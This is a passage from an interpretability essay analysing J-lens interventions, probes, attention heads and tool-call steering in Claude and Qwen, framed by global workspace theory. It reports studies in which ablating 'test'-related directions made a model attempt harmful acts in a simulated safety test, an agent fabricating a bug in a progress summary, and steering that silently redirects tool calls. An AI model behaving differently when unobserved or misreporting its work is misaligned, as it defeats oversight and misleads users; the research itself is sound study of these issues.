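For the travel assistant, whether the probe shows "China" as predicted therefore depends on how the experimenter builds it. A probe built from the J-space part of the activation would show China as soon as the swap was made, while one built from the whole activation could keep showing France.

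### When a disagreeing probe counts

Huang and Wang cite earlier work in which a vision-language model answered a question about an image wrongly, even though a probe could read the information it needed from its internal activations. A correct probe reading therefore doesn't show that the model uses that information.

A probe that still reads the old value is evidence against a coordinated switch only if something in the set of readouts depends on what the probe measures. The experimenter can check this by intervening on the part of the activation that the probe measures. In the travel example, the experimenter would change the remainder from France to China while clamping the J-space coordinates, then measure the capital, currency, report and tool call in separate branches.

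If none of the consumers changes, the probe is probably reading something they don't use, and the probe should stay out of the joint switch rate. If the tool call changes to China, it uses the remainder, so an old probe reading after a J-space swap means that the swap left in place some content the tool call uses. If the tool call also stays at "FR" after that swap, the swap had a real partial effect.

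The 6% figure for two-hop questions may not hold for other tasks. The line-width experiment and Viswanath's comment both suggest that content outside the J-space can have its own effects. The information a probe reads might affect how the assistant continues a text, even if it doesn't affect which capital the assistant names.

Whatever refills the J-space may also read the remainder. Swapping the remainder changed 28% of answers when the J-space was free to respond, and clamping the J-space removed most of that effect, so something must carry the concept from the remainder into the J-space. After a swap at a single layer, the old remainder could restore France to the J-space in the same way a few layers later. The probe's reading would then be an early sign that the swap won't last, even if nothing else reads the remainder directly.

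Comparing trials that use the same two countries can help show whether the probe's reading is related to the intervention's failure. If the probe reads France more strongly in trials where the capital stays "Paris", it measures something related to the failure. If its reading is the same whether or not the capital changes, there is less reason to think the old content it detects affects the answer. The comparison shows only a correlation, so the experimenter would still need to change the remainder to establish a cause.

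### Nanda's replication on Qwen

Anthropic sent Nanda an advance draft of the study, and he, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated parts of it on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They computed the J-lens from 25 text samples of 128 tokens each, compared with 1,000 samples for Claude. Gurnee and colleagues found that as few as ten samples gave good results, so the smaller number is probably not a serious problem.

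Swaps had a weak but positive effect on Qwen's verbal reports. The multilingual results replicated both when the team read the hidden concept and when they intervened on it. Nanda also counts the experiments on typing errors and associated concepts as successes, although the scores on associated concepts looked poor because the data set accepted only one correct answer. The experiments on arithmetic and on planning rhymes in poetry failed. Nanda thinks this could be because the team made a mistake or because Qwen is a weaker model.

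The two-hop result matters most for the argument here, but it was ambiguous. Swapping the hidden step seemed at first to have a weak effect. But Nanda and his colleagues also swapped the answer for comparison, and this turned out to "strictly dominate" swapping the step, though on some individual prompts the two were comparably effective. Neither pattern matches Claude, in which swapping the step had an effect at layers where swapping the answer did not.

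Nanda attributes this result to the questions being too easy. The team could use only questions that Qwen answers without writing out its reasoning, and these included pairs such as France and Paris, whose representations may be related by simple addition. If so, swapping France partly swaps Paris too. That explanation is plausible, but the data don't confirm it, because the result also fits a model that goes almost directly from the clue to the answer and barely uses the hidden country.

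Harder questions would help, as would questions whose answers have no obvious association with the hidden concept. He and Wu's method could be used to create these. The prompt could give an invented table in which France has locker code 4 and China has code 9, then ask for the code of the country that makes champagne. The model is unlikely to already associate China with 9, so a change in its answer from 4 to 9 would mean that it had looked up the new country in the table.

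The Claude experiments counted how often the new answer became the model's first choice, while Nanda's team measured the change in the new answer's probability. A small average change could come from a few questions where the swap worked completely or from many where it shifted the probability slightly. This matters for a joint test because only the first case might include trials where every readout switches.

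Nanda still finds the evidence as a whole convincing. He accepts that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory and that the J-lens gives useful access to it, but he is less sure of the finer claims about its properties. His replication supports the general phenomenon in a second family of models, but it doesn't independently support the specific claim that swapping a hidden factual step takes effect before the answer exists.

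### How an incomplete write imitates a local effect

Even on Claude, 30 to 46% of the two-hop swaps failed to produce the new answer. In those cases, the answer may not have depended on the hidden concept, or the swap may have replaced only part of the concept.

The difference matters most when there are several readouts. Suppose the capital and currency lookups both use the same representation of the country, but respond to different directions within it. Let δ be the complete change from France to China and δ̂ the part that the swap actually writes. If consumer i responds along the direction uᵢ, it receives the fraction

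$$\rho_i = \frac{u_i \cdot \hat{\delta}}{u_i \cdot \delta}$$

of the full change. Suppose the capital lookup receives 0.7 and the currency lookup 0.4, and each switches once it receives more than half. The model will answer "Beijing" and "euro". This looks like a local effect on the capital, although both lookups use one representation and a complete swap would change both.

Making the swap 1.5 times as strong raises the fractions to 1.05 and 0.6, so the currency also switches. But if the swap contains nothing that the currency lookup responds to, the currency's fraction is zero at any strength, and varying the strength can't distinguish an incomplete write from a separate copy of the country.

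In the wider test of swaps between countries, months, animals and number words, some swaps may have failed because the change was in the right direction but too small. When a swap failed, which happened in all 48 number-word trials at normal strength, Claude usually still gave the original answer, but the answer for the new concept often appeared lower in its ranking. Doubling the strength also improved the results.

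The direction of a swap matters as well as its strength. Gurnee and colleagues repeated their swaps using directions from two older methods. The logit lens reads an intermediate activation as if it came from the last layer, and the tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output from that activation. In all three Claude models, swaps along either method's directions changed the answer less often than J-lens swaps. The model and the way it answered the questions were the same, so the lower success rates must come from the directions.

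The problem is worse for names that span several tokens, because the J-lens has a direction for each token but none for "Tchaikovsky" as a whole. The researchers instead built a "template" direction for each name from the model's average activation just before the name was due to appear in a text, adjusted for what other words have in common. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, Claude answered "Russian". Swapping the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven template changed the answer to "German", and the reverse swap also worked. Neither swap worked with the J-lens directions for the first fragments of the names, "tch" and "beeth".

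An experimenter who tried only the fragments might have wrongly concluded that the composer's identity played no part in the answer. Across 112 pairs, J-lens swaps were much less successful when the hidden concept needed more than one token, while template swaps did not show this drop. However, templates sometimes show the final answer in early layers where the J-lens shows the hidden step, so a successful template swap needs the same check that it did not insert the final answer directly.

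Huang and Wang address incomplete writing in vision-language models by using several tokens for each concept. Even an ordinary word can be tokenized in more than one way. In Qwen3-VL's vocabulary, "bicycle" is a single token with a space before it, but without the space it becomes "b" and "icycle". Their lens measures how activations in a model's image-processing and language parts affect its final text representations. When they apply it to an image, they also subtract the average activation over other photographs, because what images have in common can otherwise hide the name of the object.

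They then changed the concept inside the model and asked questions that required reasoning about the image. These changes could redirect answers that took several steps, or affect several aspects of the later reasoning. They found similar effects across tasks in several families of models, although the models differed in their internal organisation. The effects generally became stronger as they used more directions for a concept, which supports the idea that some single-direction swaps fail because of the edit itself.

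However, a larger set may include the expected answers. If the set for China includes "Beijing" or "yuan", the model's answer about the capital or currency may change because the experimenter wrote it in directly. The gain from a larger set is therefore better evidence of shared content when the set contains names and close synonyms of the concept but none of the expected answers.

Removing a concept raises a similar difficulty. Nanda expects errors in the J-lens directions to matter more for interventions than for reading. The experimenter can compensate for an incomplete ablation by subtracting more of the direction than the activation contained, but this also adds more of the direction's error. In his team's preliminary study of Chinese tokens that mean roughly "what does this mean", ablating the tokens had little effect on whether Qwen recognised puns and poems. Subtracting them more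 strongly did reduce recognition, but only when the team intervened at several positions.

The experimenter can widen the swap in stages to tell an incomplete write from a local effect. In the travel example, the first swap would use only the directions for "France" and "China". The second would add other forms of the names, and the third would use the average difference between whole activations for the two countries. Averaging over prompts that ask different questions, as Gurnee and colleagues did for their probes, would keep any one answer from dominating that difference. If widening the swap changes the currency as well as the capital, while the day of departure and the first sight on the list stay the same, the earlier partial effect probably came from an incomplete write. If the currency is still the euro after the widest swap, made at a layer that the currency lookup has not yet read,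 the currency answer more likely has another source.

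## Effects on later text, reports and actions

In the experiments so far, nearly every answer was the first word after the prompt. If content is available to many consumers, it should also affect what the model says and does much later, such as an explanation several sentences on or a tool call after some planning. These delayed readouts are closer to what Baars meant by access, but they are harder to score because the new content may be present in the model without becoming relevant to the text, and because every word the model writes in the meantime becomes input for what follows.

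### A planted concept

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked it to report whatever it detected. They added the J-lens direction for one concept at every token of this message, but not at the tokens of the answer. Across 100 concepts, the model named the planted one in most trials. When the concept was "lightning", for example, the word first appeared where the answer had to name the thought.

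Unlike the France swap, this intervention did not cover the answer's position, so "lightning" could reach that position only if attention copied something forward from the message. The result is therefore evidence that the network itself distributes the content.

Claude naming a planted concept is weaker evidence that it noticed an intrusion. When the researchers wrote the opening of the answer themselves, claiming that the model had detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant", although nobody had planted that concept. "Elephant" was also among the top J-lens readings at a comma in the user's message. A model that has to name a thought may name whatever the J-space contained while it was reading. Planting a concept changes that content, so naming the concept doesn't show whether the model can tell it from one of its own.

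The part of a concept's vector in the J-space produced reports nearly as often as the J-lens direction did. The rest of the vector produced few reports, even at several times the strength. This matches the earlier result for swaps, where the rest of the vector hardly affected which sport the model named.

### When silence counts

An unchanged readout counts against global access only if it would have changed had the content arrived naturally. Suppose the experimenter plants "lightning" in the model and scores only the first sentence of the answer. If the word is missing, the trial looks like a partial effect, even though a model that had come to think of lightning in the ordinary way would probably not have mentioned it there either.

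The rescaled score m already enforces this rule, because it divides by the difference between the readout's values on the two unedited prompts. If the travel assistant gives the same advice about socks for France and China, that difference is zero and m is undefined. The experimenter should leave out such a readout or ask a question whose answer depends on the country.

Asking about the country can also undo the intervention, because the model may infer France again from the Louvre. Planting the concept of lightning avoids this problem, since nothing in the message suggests lightning or anything that lightning replaces. For the same reason, it is an easier case than a swap, which has to displace a concept that the prompt still supports.

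Delay alone should impair readouts less in a transformer than in a person. Gurnee and colleagues point out that human working memory fades within seconds, whereas attention can retrieve any earlier representation, provided that the model computed it at an earlier layer. Attention at layer 20, for example, reads earlier tokens only as they stood on entering layer 20. If the experimenter writes China into the activations of the user's message at layer 40, no computation below layer 40 can use it directly, however many tokens later it runs. The change can reach those lower layers only through a word the model writes, because the model processes that word from the first layer up.

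An experimenter could test the effect of delay by inserting 10, 100 or 1,000 tokens of unrelated text before the question. If the report weakened with distance while a real China prompt still produced the right answer, the swap would have omitted something the model needs for retrieval.

### A planned word that changes an earlier one

The J-lens sometimes shows a word before the model writes it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the line "The soldier marched into the night," and it completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers internally replaced "fight" with "light", the second line became "Prepared to face the morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed as well.

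"Morning" is the more informative change. The swap could have produced "light" just by making the model more likely to output that word. But "morning" was not part of the swap, so the model must have used the planned ending to choose a word that leads up to it.

The two words are not independent readouts, because "light" is a natural continuation of "morning" even without the swap. Two further runs would separate the effect of the swap from the effect of the earlier word. In one, the experimenter stops the swap after "morning" and checks whether the line still ends in "light". In the other, the experimenter continues the swap but replaces "morning" with "coming". If the model still writes "light", the plan has persisted without "morning" to prompt it. The couplet is a single example, and Nanda's team did not reproduce rhyme planning on Qwen.

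### Heads that relay content between tokens

If attention carries "lightning" from the message to the answer, some attention heads must do the carrying. When a head attends to an earlier token with the vector v, it adds W_OV·v to the current token, where W_OV is a matrix that the head learned in training. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads whose matrices favour J-lens directions. They scored every head in the workspace layers, the middle layers in which the J-space carries coherent content, on two measures:

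- Gain is the average length of W_OV·v over the J-lens directions, divided by its average for random directions.
- Label preservation is high if the direction for "France" still points towards "France", rather than towards some other word, after the head has transformed it. The researchers subtracted the score for random directions, so a head that copies everything gets no credit.

They ranked each head by the worse of its two results and took the top 1%. They call these broadcast heads, although the weights alone show only what a head could copy, not whether it attends to it. To test what these heads do, the researchers set the heads' outputs to zero at every token and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random heads from the same layers.

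| Readout | Relay heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which the model reports a planted concept | falls from 0.54 to 0.09 | rises slightly |
| Top 25 J-lens words that remain in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions in ordinary text where the predicted next word changes | 5% | 2% |

The ablation has a partial effect, but it provides evidence about the routes information takes through the model rather than the number of copies of a concept. To report "lightning", the model must move the concept from the message to the answer, and removing the heads cuts much of that route. The next word of an ordinary document often depends on grammar, recent words, or something the model computes at the current token. Those computations can continue through other heads and through the residual stream at that position. The model could therefore have a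 single representation of lightning even if the ablation causes a large loss in one readout and a small loss in the other.

The comparison is weak because the two readouts came from different texts and did not depend on the same content. Few positions in an ordinary document need a concept from far back, so a figure of 5% could hide large effects at those that do. A better test would plant "lightning" and continue from the same state in two branches, with the model naming the thought in one and the sound that follows it in the other. If removing the heads eliminated both "lightning" and "thunder", the two answers would share a route. If the model could still answer "thunder", that lookup would have its own route.

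The heads might also support the act of reporting, apart from carrying the concept. To test this, the experimenter could remove the heads and inject the concept "lightning" directly at the answer tokens. If the report came back, the heads' main role was to supply the concept.

Removing the relay heads had less effect on a second kind of report, in which Claude narrates its stream of consciousness. Claude normally uses the language of feeling and experience in these reports, and it writes more mechanically when the researchers remove the strongest J-space directions. Removing the relay heads produced about a third of that change. Some of the content behind these reports probably arises near where the model uses it, or reaches that point through other heads.

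### From a plan to a choice

Gurnee and colleagues tested an intervention on a simple action, choosing between two letters. They showed Claude a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, and said that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. They told it to consider whether to repeat or switch, then answer with a single character. The J-lens showed words like "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, although the prompt named both strategies. When the researchers exchanged these directions between the two prompts, Claude's choice flipped in both cases. The directions represented a strategy rather than a letter, so Claude still had to use the history to select the letter. The researchers did not ask Claude to explain its choice in a separate branch, so it is unknown whether its explanation would have changed too.

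Another experiment removed the J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" during a simulated safety test. The share of runs in which the model called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted a harmful act rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

These figures are rates over runs, so they don't show whether the two changes occurred together. After the ablation, about 175 of the 180 runs contained no mention of a test. Even if mentioning a test and attempting harm were unrelated, we would expect about 12.6 of the 13 harmful attempts to fall in those runs, so a cross-tabulation would add little. A weaker ablation that left the mention in about half the runs would be far more informative. The removed directions also include those for words like "testing", so the ablation may have made it harder for the model to say that the situation was a test, in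 addition to any effect on recognising one.

Training provides further evidence that reports and behaviour draw on the same content. Gurnee and colleagues took unfinished tasks, added a question asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect, and trained it only on its answer about ethical principles. They then tested it without the question. In one test, the model had to summarise its progress after an agent had failed to find a software bug and fabricated one. Training lowered the model's average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the J-lens directions for 176 related words, such as "ethical" and "honestly", raised the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the original model's score at 0.25.

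Training the model on what it would say when asked also changed its behaviour when it wasn't asked, and most of that change depended on the J-space. In a second test, of hidden deceptive instructions, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, but the ablation raised it only to 0.23. Some of that improvement depended on other content or on directions missing from the researchers' list. Neither test scored both the reflection and the behaviour after the same ablation, as a joint test would require.

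### Tool calls as readouts

A tool call involves at least three decisions: whether to call a tool, which tool to call, and what arguments to pass. Researchers have intervened on each, and the results suggest that experimenters should score the decisions separately.

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) examines whether a model calls a tool at all, comparing requests whose verb asks for execution with matching requests that ask for analysis. Patching the activation from an execution request into an analysis request can make the model call a tool. This works at the verb in earlier layers and at the last prompt token in later ones. At layer 24, patching the last token produced a call on every held-out analysis request. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) reports that steering along a single direction raises or lowers the rate of calls without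 much effect on which tool the model selects.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, changed which tool a model calls. For each of 15 tools, they averaged the activation at the last prompt token over a few example requests. They then added the difference between two tools' averages to the activation for a new request. Across eight open models, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56 to 78% of the 210 ordered pairs of tools. Without the edit, the models named that tool in at most 1% of pairs.

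The edit worked best at the last layer, where it can change only the first token of the call, so it cannot switch between tools whose names begin with the same token, such as "get_weather" and "get_news". In the middle layers, the edit did more than raise the scores of the tools' names. When Wu and colleagues removed the part of the direction that raises those scores, 92 to 100% of the switches in the middle layers still occurred. At the last layer, at most two of the 210 pairs still switched.

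The arguments often changed along with the tool. When Wu and colleagues steered a request for Tokyo's weather from the weather tool to a search tool, the input "Tokyo" became the query "weather in Tokyo". If the edit is made at the last layer, shared internal content cannot explain why these two readouts changed together, because later tokens have no access to the edited activation. The edit affects them only through the first token of the new tool name. Wu and colleagues got similar arguments when they supplied the new name without steering.

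They also tried to change an argument directly by steering "Tokyo" towards "Paris" while keeping the tool fixed, but no argument changed in 30 trials on Gemma 3 4B. However, they edited only the last token of the prompt, so the model could still copy "Tokyo" from the request. The result may therefore resemble that of the language experiment, in which a swap at the question left the words of the passage intact. Editing the position where the model writes the argument remains untested.

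*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) reports that the steering methods it surveyed treated the decision as an on/off choice or a swap between two tools. None of these studies scored a tool call and a verbal report of the same content together.

### When the model reads its own words

Wu and colleagues' last-layer edit affects later output only through the text the model has already written. In any delayed readout, earlier text can also account for part of the effect. For example, an agent that has written "Rome" in a tool call can copy the city from there into its later explanation.

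A model can argue in support of text already written in its response even when its internal state conflicts with that text. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of options without an obvious right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. They then started its response with the option it had not preferred. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens just after this choice, yet in 88% of cases Claude went on to argue for the inserted option. When the inserted text was a false statement of fact, or a choice that plainly contradicted a described person's views, Claude argued for it in only 3% of cases and otherwise corrected itself or stopped. An explanation that agrees with the text is therefore poor evidence of the model's internal content, especially when the text contains nothing obviously false.

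Written reasoning has a similar effect. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it made Claude's mathematics more robust to ablation because the text contains intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold. An ablation in the middle of such an answer may have little effect because the model can read the number it needs in what it has already written. The timing of a swap matters for the same reason. If the experimenter replaces Paris with Rome before the model starts reasoning, the model can write "Rome" in an early sentence, which then influences everything after it. If the swap comes later, the model can still read "Paris" in its earlier sentences, which can counteract the swap.

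Gurnee and colleagues consider it reasonable to count writing and rereading text as one way in which the model computes with its workspace. On this view, an agent that writes "Rome" and then uses it everywhere has broadcast it. Writing gives the model unlimited steps, but a choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits per step, far less than a vector of several thousand numbers can. The view may be right for the agent as a whole, but broadcast through text doesn't establish global access inside the network, so the experimenter should report effects that pass through text separately from effects inside the network.

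### Replacing Paris with Rome in an agent

A trial that does this could start with the message "I'm staying right by the Eiffel Tower on Saturday. Should I pack an umbrella?" The agent has a weather tool that takes a city and a day. At one layer, the experimenter replaces Paris with Rome at every token of the message, saves the state and continues in four branches:

| Readout | Continuation | Without the swap | Predicted after the swap |
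|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | "The river through this city is the" | Seine | Tiber |
| Tool call | The agent makes its weather call | Paris, Saturday | Rome, Saturday |
| Explanation | The user asks which city's forecast matters for the trip, and why | Paris | Rome |
| Probe | A city probe reads the first token after the message | Paris | Rome |

To name the river, the model has to recall a fact instead of repeating the new name. As in the France trial, the day and the landmark that the user mentioned should stay the same. The experimenter should record the first city named in the explanation and any later correction, because the model may correct itself halfway through, given that the Eiffel Tower isn't in Rome. As before, the experimenter should also check that something besides the written vector changed the probe's reading.

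A variant in which the user writes "Paris" would test whether the tool call copies the city's name from the message. If the call now stays at "Paris" while the river still becomes the Tiber, it probably does. The intervention would then have only a partial effect, and copying could explain why the argument stayed the same in Wu and colleagues' trials.

The explanation branch contains no tool call, so it avoids feedback from one. To measure that feedback, the experimenter adds a further set of runs in which the call comes first and the experimenter chooses its city. Let P(s, w) be the probability that the explanation names Rome, where s is the city that the swap or its absence puts in the internal state and w is the city in the written call. The total change is

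$$P(\text{Rome},\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris},\text{Paris}) = \big[P(\text{Rome},\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris},\text{Rome})\big] + \big[P(\text{Paris},\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris},\text{Paris})\big]$$

The term in the first brackets is the effect of the swap with the text held at Rome, and the other is the effect of the text alone. Suppose the explanation names Rome in 90% of runs when the text and the internal state are both set to Rome, in 80% when only the text is, in 30% when only the internal state is, and in 2% when neither is. Of the total change of 88 points, the text accounts for 78 and the swap for 10. With "Paris" in the text, the same swap adds 28 points. The swap has a smaller effect in the first comparison because the text alone already raises the rate to 80%, so the experimenter should report the swap's effect under both texts.

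The experimenter also has to generate the tool call and the explanation from the same saved state to pair them. If each switched in 60% of runs, both could switch together in anywhere from 20% to 60% of runs. At 20%, the agent would often look up one city and tell the user about another. Wu and colleagues warn that someone with access to a model's activations could redirect its tool calls without any sign of this in its response. Scoring each pair together would show how often the agent's explanation reveals the change.

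## Ambiguous input and the interpretation that wins

In the swaps described so far, the experimenter chose the new content and wrote it into the model, often at many places at once. Another approach is to give the model ambiguous input and let it settle on an interpretation. If a word could mean either France or China and the model settles on China, global access predicts that the capital, the currency, the report and the tool call will all match China. Because the experimenter hasn't written China into each copy, this approach removes one way a swap can produce false coordination.

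### Ignition in the brain

In the neuronal version of global workspace theory, a content enters the workspace through ignition, which Dehaene and Naccache describe as a late and sudden change. About 250 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, activity that has crossed a threshold amplifies itself and spreads into a sustained state across the prefrontal cortex and many other areas. It also strengthens the circuits that first processed the stimulus. A stimulus below the threshold produces only a brief, limited wave of activity in specialised circuits.

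Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, writes the probability of ignition as

$$P(\text{ignition} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(s - s_0)}}$$

where s is the strength of the stimulus, s₀ is the threshold and β is the steepness. With a threshold of 0.5 and a β of 40, raising the strength from 0.45 to 0.55 raises the probability from 12% to 88%. With a β of 4, the same change raises it only from 45% to 55%.

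The distribution of brain responses at the threshold also has two peaks. If someone sees a briefly flashed word on half the trials, the average response is moderate, but the individual responses are mostly either strong or weak. A graded process would produce moderate responses on most trials.

Ignition therefore combines a sudden choice of one interpretation with the distribution of the chosen content. An experiment can show the sudden choice without showing the distribution, and only the distribution bears directly on global access.

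### Mixing two countries in one token

A language model begins by converting each token into a vector, its embedding. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country's name with a weighted mixture of two countries' embeddings:

$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", with the mixture in place of the blank. For each combination, they raised α from 0 (only country B) to 1 (only country A) and recorded the activation at that token in every layer. They then measured how far the activation had moved from B to A:

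$$\text{share} = \frac{(h - h_B)\cdot(h_A - h_B)}{\lVert h_A - h_B\rVert^2}$$

Here h is the activation for the mixture, and h_A and h_B are the activations for the unmixed countries in the same sentence and layer. The share is 0 for unmixed B and 1 for unmixed A by construction.

In the early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to α. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them as α changed. This measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so it is separate evidence that something changes at the depth where the J-lens begins to show coherent content. In somewhat earlier layers, the J-lens showed a country's name only when the input was fairly unambiguous, but by 38% depth it showed one even for the most ambiguous mixtures.

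The researchers also measured how much α had to change to move the share from 10% to 90%. The required change shrank sharply between about 21% and 42% of the model's depth. It shrank at slightly earlier layers for the two countries' J-lens directions than for the part of the activation outside the J-space.

Finally, they chose the most ambiguous α for each pair and compared the shares across sentences. Early in the model, most shares were near 0.5. About halfway through, the shares in the J-space had split into two groups near 0 and 1, while many outside it were still near 0.5. Deeper in the model, both sets of shares had two peaks.

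These two peaks come from different sentences, whereas in the brain experiments the same stimulus can lead to either outcome. A transformer computes essentially the same activations every time it receives exactly the same input, so repeating a trial would add nothing. The two peaks could arise because each sentence has a slightly different threshold. If the thresholds were spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 and each transition were 0.05 wide, only a quarter of the sentences would have a share between 10% and 90% at an α of 0.5. The two peaks would then follow from the narrow transitions, so they add little independent evidence of ignition.

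If the activation at this token contained two equally large copies of the country that switched at different values of α, the total share would pause near 0.5 between the two switches. The switch was sharp, and few shares were near 0.5 in the later layers, so most of the difference between the countries seems to switch together. A small copy could still switch separately without being detected. If it made up 5% of the squared difference, the total share would reach 0.95 without it, and the currency lookup might depend on that copy alone.

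The researchers recorded only activations at the mixed token and didn't ask the model for the capital or the currency, so the experiment doesn't show whether later answers would have followed the winning country.

### What the added analyses changed

In the first draft of their commentary, written while the study was still developing, Dehaene and Naccache said that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated" and proposed three tests. The first was to present a stimulus at graded strengths, such as an image at different contrasts, and check whether the J-space switched on abruptly while earlier layers responded gradually. The second was to present stimuli exactly at threshold and look for two peaks in the distribution across runs. The third was to ask the model to hold two concepts in mind, because contents that compete for a limited workspace should interfere with each other.

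They later added a note that the mixture results show an all-or-none choice in the later layers, but they left the original sentence in place. That seems right, since the new analyses answer only part of their request. The mixture always contains two countries, so it tests how the model selects between them, whereas a faint image tests whether a single content enters at all. The closest equivalent to a faint image would be to mix "France" with a neutral embedding and look for a strength below which "France" has only local effects.

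The results on competition are also mixed. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to copy a sentence while concentrating on two things. When these were citrus fruits and farm animals, they hardly interfered with each other. At tokens where the J-lens showed one, it showed the other 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if they were unrelated. When Claude concentrated on a concept and the answer to an arithmetic problem, the two appeared together at only 9% of such tokens, compared with an expected 29%. Adding the second task also reduced the share of trials in which the arithmetic answer appeared near the top of the J-lens, from 95% to 72%.

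Two unrelated concepts can share the J-space, while two readings of one word exclude each other. The sharp choice between France and China may therefore result more from identifying a word than from competition for the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether the competition they observe resembles ignition in the brain.

### Sharp choices without a workspace

A steep function is enough to turn a gradually changing input into a sharp choice, and a network can build one from layers that each amplify differences slightly. If each of ten successive layers multiplies small differences around the midpoint by 1.5, together they multiply them by about 58. Local inhibition can also produce a sharp choice when the circuits for the two countries weaken each other, so that a slight advantage for one grows. In both cases, the result might reach only one downstream readout.

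Ordinary language models switch sharply in this way even between function words, a choice that presumably needs no workspace. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" as its last word. They blended the two activations at the last token after the first layer, then ran the remaining layers. As the blend moved from one prompt to the other, the output of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed, then jumped, then hardly changed again.

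Janiak and colleagues repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper as training progressed, while untrained models responded almost linearly. Training therefore produces sharp boundaries, but they measured only the final activation at the last token, so their result doesn't show whether several downstream readouts fall on the same side of a boundary.

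Rahbar's index, which measures how abruptly a probe's accuracy rises from layer to layer, has a similar limitation. The average steepness was 113 with real labels and 12 with shuffled labels, so the index responds to real linguistic information. But most of the tasks concern grammar, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject, and according to global workspace theory, this kind of processing runs automatically. An abrupt rise is therefore poor evidence that content has entered a workspace. Rahbar also predicted that stronger input would produce steeper transitions, as ignition would suggest, but the results did not confirm this.

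The chosen next word can also change abruptly, because a small drop in one word's score can put another word first. A threshold experiment therefore needs to record the continuous scores as well as the chosen words.

### Copy suppression as a local effect

An attention head in GPT-2 Small, a model with twelve layers, makes exactly this kind of adjustment. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, describe what the head, L10H7, does in three steps:

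1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text.
2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of that word.
3. It lowers the word's score as the next token.

For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour "love". The head lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. Another text has just mentioned a tourist area in Beijing and continues with "A university in". Here the head lowers the score of "Beijing", and the correct next word is "Northeastern".

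The head performs copy suppression for much of the vocabulary. When the researchers calculated its effect from its weights, 85% of tokens were among the ten whose scores fell most when the head attended to them. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 77% of its effect on the model's predictions.

Ablating L10H7 in the Beijing text should raise the score of "Beijing" and may change the next word. Most of the head's effect on the model's prediction error goes directly to the output scores, so few other computations should change. A probe in an earlier layer must give the same reading, because information flows only forwards. The model should still associate Beijing with China. But if it writes "Beijing", the later text may change because that word becomes part of the model's input.

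The measured effect may be smaller than the head's real contribution, because another head, L11H10, also suppresses copying and often compensates for the loss. When McDougall and colleagues instead removed three heads that copy a name to the output, L10H7 and L11H10 had less to suppress, and their weaker suppression accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. Similarly, if an experimenter removes the winning country and its name keeps a high score, that may be because later heads have stopped suppressing it.

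A local mechanism can also affect several readouts at once. Suppose a larger model has a similar head and the user mentions Beijing. The next word, the report and the city in a tool call might all repeat "Beijing", so ablating the head could make "Beijing" more likely in all three. That would look coordinated even though the model's information about the city had not changed. The capital and the currency are better readouts here if neither word has appeared in the text, because the model has to retrieve them.

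### A threshold experiment with several readouts

No experiment described here combines ambiguous input with several consumers. One could do so as follows:

1. Use a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", which doesn't favour either country, and put a mixture of France and China in the blank.
2. In each trial, add a small random vector to the mixture. This supplies the variation that repeated presentations have in the brain. The vector should be too small to change any answer when the country is unmixed.
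3. Adjust the mixture until the model reports France in about half the trials, then collect new trials at that setting.
4. Continue from the same state in separate branches that ask for the capital, the currency, the country and a weather query. Record whether each answer fits France, China or neither.
5. Find the layer at which the activation settles on one country. In trials where France won, patch in some of China at one layer before this point and, in separate runs, at one layer after it.

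A sensible first step would be to check that the model makes a sharp choice. Janiak and colleagues found an almost linear response in Qwen2-0.5B when the two prompts had similar meanings, and two countries may be similar enough for this to happen. The difference between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller in larger models.

At the threshold, each readout follows either of the two countries about half the time, which makes joint scoring more informative. Four independent readouts would all follow the same country in about 12.5% of trials, while four readouts of a single choice would nearly always agree.

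Agreement among the consumers doesn't establish a single choice, because they all receive the same evidence. Suppose the capital lookup selects France when France's share of the evidence exceeds 0.48, and the currency lookup does so above 0.52. If the random vectors spread that share evenly between 0.40 and 0.60, the two lookups disagree in only 20% of trials, even though each selects separately. With identical thresholds, they would never disagree. Distinguishing one shared choice from separate choices that agree requires patching.

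| | One choice that all consumers use | Inhibition that affects one consumer | A separate choice for each consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials without a patch | All readouts follow the same country, even when the evidence is almost balanced. | One readout switches sharply, while the scores for the others change gradually with the mixture. | Each readout switches sharply, but they disagree when the evidence falls between their thresholds. |
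| A small push towards China before the choice | All readouts switch at the same strength. | One readout switches abruptly, and the others shift slightly. | Each readout switches at its own strength. |
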